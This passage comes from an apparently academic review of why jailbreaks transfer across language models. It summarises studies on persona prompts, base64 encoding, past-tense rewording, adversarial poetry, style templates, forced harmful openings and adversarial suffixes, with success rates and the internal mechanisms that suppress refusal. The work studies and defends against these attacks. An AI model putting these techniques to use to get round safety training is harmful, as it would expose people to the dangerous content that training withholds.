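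and it should transfer only if both conditions hold for the target as well. A cipher should fail on a model too weak to read it, which may be one reason Angell and colleagues saw ciphers transfer less often than personas.

Wei and colleagues tried their attacks on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
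|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AIM persona | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Request encoded in base64 | 3 | 34 | 38 |

The encoded requests failed on GPT-3.5 because it mostly couldn't read them. Claude refused every AIM prompt, and it also refused a harmless question set in the same role-play, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format. The AIM role-play thus led two other models to comply but Claude to refuse, which counts against the strong version of the surface explanation.

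The content of an instruction matters too. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when told to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, but only two when told to begin with a greeting.

All three models were commercial, so Wei and colleagues couldn't check which forms the safety training had covered. Without that information, mismatched generalization is hard to refute, because any successful attack can count as evidence of a gap. Experiments that change the training data are more informative.

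### Past and future tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the request as a success if any of them drew a harmful answer. The table gives success rates in percent. GPT-4 judged the answers for every column except the fourth.

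| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
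| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

Repeated tries explain only part of the increase, since a single rewording already worked 57% of the time on GPT-4o.

Resistance to one kind of attack didn't carry over to the other. According to the Llama judge, suffixes made on Vicuna and past-tense rewording each worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5, but on GPT-4o the suffixes worked 1% of the time and the past tense 65%. R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist suffixes, was the most vulnerable of all the models to the past tense. The weak form predicts this pattern if each developer had fixed one weakness and left another.

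Changing the tense also changes the meaning, because a question about what people once did is more like a question about history than a request for instructions. The future-tense versions are a partial control, since they also depart from the original wording. They hardly worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the past tense's success on that model. On Gemma 2 and R2D2, the success rates of the two tenses were much closer.

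Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while wrongful refusals of borderline harmless requests rose only from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never worked, but wrongful refusals reached 22%. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to block most of the attacks on requests the model hadn't seen in training.

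OpenAI's separate input filter for the o1 models had a similar weakness. It blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. If the filter works differently from a chat model's refusals, two different mechanisms were sensitive to the same change in wording. However, the filter's design isn't public, and some of the historical questions may in fact have been less dangerous.

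### Verse, lists and sentence templates

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of prompt form, on 25 models available in late 2025. DeepSeek R1 turned 1,200 harmful requests into verse using one fixed set of instructions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the prose versions to 43.1% for the verse. The poems were not optimized against any target model, so overfitting to a source model can't have limited their success.

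Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and 57 for Google's, but only 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the prose requests and 0.6% of the poems. Verse therefore doesn't disable refusal in every model, which fits the weak form of the explanation better than the strong one. The increase was 5.1 points for GPT-5, 1.6 for GPT-5 mini and 0.7 for GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not be able to work out the request in a poem.

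The poems also used metaphor, which can hide a request's harm as well as change its style. Testing literal requests in rhyme and metaphorical requests in prose would help separate these effects, but the study included neither.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 requests from existing benchmarks and removed phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful core. The original requests succeeded more often than the stripped ones in 32 of 36 models. Part of this difference may arise because a bare topic isn't clearly a request, so a model can respond with a harmless description.

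Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, some of which asked for a list or a poem. Harmful requests in the style used for training then succeeded much more often. Adding a few refusals written in that style largely prevented the increase in this model and two others. A model can learn from harmless examples to treat a style as a sign that a request is safe. If developers use similar instruction data, their models could learn the same false cue even if their refusal mechanisms differ. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies the same idea to open reasoning models, treating individual trigger words and formatting as shortcuts.

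Grammar can also act as a cue. After training on questions with a fixed sentence pattern, a model may answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", an example from Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They looked for such patterns, or templates, in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose data is public. They then added text from two kinds of ordinary task to 1,000 harmful requests. Without the added text, the model refused about 40% of the requests. The table shows the percentage it refused with the added text.

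| Added text | Reasoning task, before the request | Reasoning task, after | Maths task, before | Maths task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 2.5 | 12.9 | 48.1 | 65.2 |
| Synonyms, same grammar | 35.7 | 38.2 | 25.1 | 66.2 |
| Antonyms, same grammar | 19.5 | 25.9 | 18.9 | 49.4 |
| Random words, same grammar | 21.5 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Paraphrase, different grammar | 34.9 | 27.1 | 54.5 | 78.5 |

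Shaib and colleagues attribute the fall in the refusal rate to 2.5% to the template, because the reasoning data contained no refusals. But synonyms barely lowered the rate, when they should have worked nearly as well as the exact wording if grammar were the main cause. Random words in the same grammatical pattern halved the rate when placed before the request but raised it when placed after. Familiar phrasing therefore seems to matter more than sentence structure. Text from the maths task raised refusal in eight of ten conditions, so adding an ordinary task doesn't reliably lower refusal.

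These figures come from a single model, and the only test of refusal on a second model, GPT-4o mini, used a single example. They show how training data can make refusal depend on wording, but provide almost no evidence about transfer.

### The first words of the answer

The form of the answer may matter as much as the form of the prompt. If $h$ is a harmful answer to request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, then

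$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is the rest of the answer. Safety training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor, which leaves the model likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The study compared each chat model with its base version, which had no safety training, on the same harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed most at the first few tokens. Forcing the base models to start with a standard refusal phrase cut their rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them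 start one.

When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, the rate fell to 2.8%. The success rate of adversarial suffixes also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The team compared the fine-tuned model with the original, so the extra refusal training may account for part of the improvement.

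Later methods extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference optimization, averaged over three models. The difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. Models also seem to recognize harm beyond the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that inserting the template tokens that mark the assistant's turn reveals a clear harm signal deep into a harmful answer.

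These findings help explain why suffix searches optimize for a response that begins by agreeing to the request. If safety training in many models acts mainly on the first words of a response, the same target will work for all of them. But the findings don't explain why a gibberish suffix that produces such an opening on Vicuna should also produce one on GPT-4.

### Readable fragments in suffixes

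Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes were partly readable. A few contained fragments that read like an instruction about how to begin the answer, which is close to the aim of the search. The researchers also had the impression that suffixes were more likely to contain recognisable structure when the search combined several requests and several source models. Other suffixes had little readable content.

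A readable fragment in a suffix could make the suffix transfer through competing objectives, because any model that follows instructions might obey the fragment. A search over several source models would tend to keep such a fragment, since an English instruction can influence all of them. Part of what looks like gibberish transferring would then be an ordinary instruction transferring.

The 2023 results suggest that the readable fragments in the suffixes are unlikely to be the main cause of transfer. On four of the five commercial models, the suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco did far better than a plain instruction to open with agreement. The comparison isn't exact, because the instruction and the fragments used different words. A direct test would measure transfer after removing the readable words from a suffix, or after keeping them and replacing the rest with random tokens.

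### Why form alone isn't enough

Nonsensical suffixes are the hardest jailbreaks to explain by wording and form alone. A random string looks as strange as an optimised one, but Arditi and colleagues found that random suffixes left the refusal signal high. Optimised suffixes of the same kind also vary greatly in strength. The meaning of the request matters little, since Ball and colleagues found that the similarity of two requests barely helped predict whether a suffix for one would work on the other. Strangeness could explain why safety training fails to cover gibberish in general, but not why one string works on two models while another, equally strange, works on neither.

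Particular tokens in the successful string may be the cue, which would fit the surface account, but that would not explain why the string works on both models. There is no obvious reason for both models to react to these tokens in the same way unless the tokens form a readable instruction or appear in a similar role in both models' training data.

Gaps in safety data also can't explain why models with identical safety training differ. Chang and colleagues' small models all had the same safety data, but those from separate pretraining runs were vulnerable to noticeably different prompts. The surface account is better at explaining the broad ranking of attack templates, much of which those models shared.

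### One process at two levels

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) looked for attention heads involved in the past-tense attack in four open models. It compared the components active in successful attacks with those active when the model refused the request in both tenses. Switching off the heads specific to successful attacks lowered the success rate from 42% to 29% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 51% to 41% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 38% to 34% in Gemma 2 9B and from 28% to 22% in OLMo 2 7B. Switching off random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

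In Llama, a simple classifier could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy from the activations of one of these heads. The past tense may therefore avoid refusal because certain heads detect it and weaken refusal. Most of the attacks still worked without the heads, however, so the heads account for only part of the effect. Park and colleagues identified the heads separately in each model and didn't test whether they correspond. Four models can share a weakness to the past tense even if tense affects refusal through a different mechanism in each.

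Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced a similar link for several kinds of jailbreak in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They separated the effect of the harmful request from that of the text the attack adds around it. The added text stopped certain attention heads, mostly in the earliest layers, from contributing to the refusal direction as they normally do. Weakening eight of these heads while the models processed plain harmful requests raised compliance from about zero to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. Weakening about twenty random heads raised it to 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively.

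The added text is a surface feature, and the heads are part of the mechanism that produces refusal. Both models come from Meta, so the similar pattern is weak evidence about models from different developers. Yin and colleagues also note that real attacks may work in other ways.

Competing objectives may also correspond to separate components inside the model. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies separate groups of attention heads for continuing text and for safety, and tests their influence by scaling their outputs.

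### A matched-prompt test

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by varying a prompt's form separately from its effect on refusal. They would test one set of prompts that have nearly the same wording and format but different effects on the refusal direction, and another set that have very different forms but lower refusal activity by the same amount.

Researchers would study transfer by measuring the drop in refusal activity in model A and the success rate on model B. The table shows invented results for two extreme cases.

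| Prompt | Drop in refusal activity on A | Success on B if only form matters | Success on B if only the effect on refusal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Small | 40% | 10% |
| Verse | Large | 40% | 40% |
| Suffix | Small | 10% | 10% |
| Suffix | Large | 10% | 40% |

With many prompts, a regression can estimate both influences at once. If $\Delta_A(p)$ is the drop that prompt $p$ causes on A, and $P_B(p)$ its chance of success on B, then

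$$\log\frac{P_B(p)}{1-P_B(p)}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta_A(p)+\gamma_{\text{form}(p)}$$

where $\gamma$ takes a separate value for each form. A positive $\beta_1$ would mean that prompts with a larger effect on A's refusal signal work better on B even among prompts of the same form. Differences in $\gamma$ would mean that form matters beyond that effect. Both could occur together if each format has its own cutoff on a common refusal signal, which would also fit the failure of Kirch and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar formats.

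Ball and colleagues' regressions resemble the first half of this test within one model, because all their prompts were suffixes from the same kind of search and those that reduced refusal activity more worked better. But low refusal activity may partly result from a decision to comply that the model has already made. Measuring the reduction on one model and success on another avoids much of this circularity, though prompts could still have strong effects on both models because the models' general representations are similar.

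To help with that problem, researchers could repeat on B the edit that Chang and colleagues made to their small models, giving each prompt the same relative refusal activity on B as on A. If the two models then failed on more of the same prompts within each form, differences in refusal activity would explain part of why attacks don't transfer. If form still predicted success after the edit, it would also be affecting success through something other than refusal activity.

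The test also requires a definition of "the same form". Any two prompts differ in some tokens, and anyone can call that difference a surface cue after seeing which prompt worked. Before running the prompts, researchers would have to choose which features to match, such as length, tense, grammar, readability and familiar phrases.
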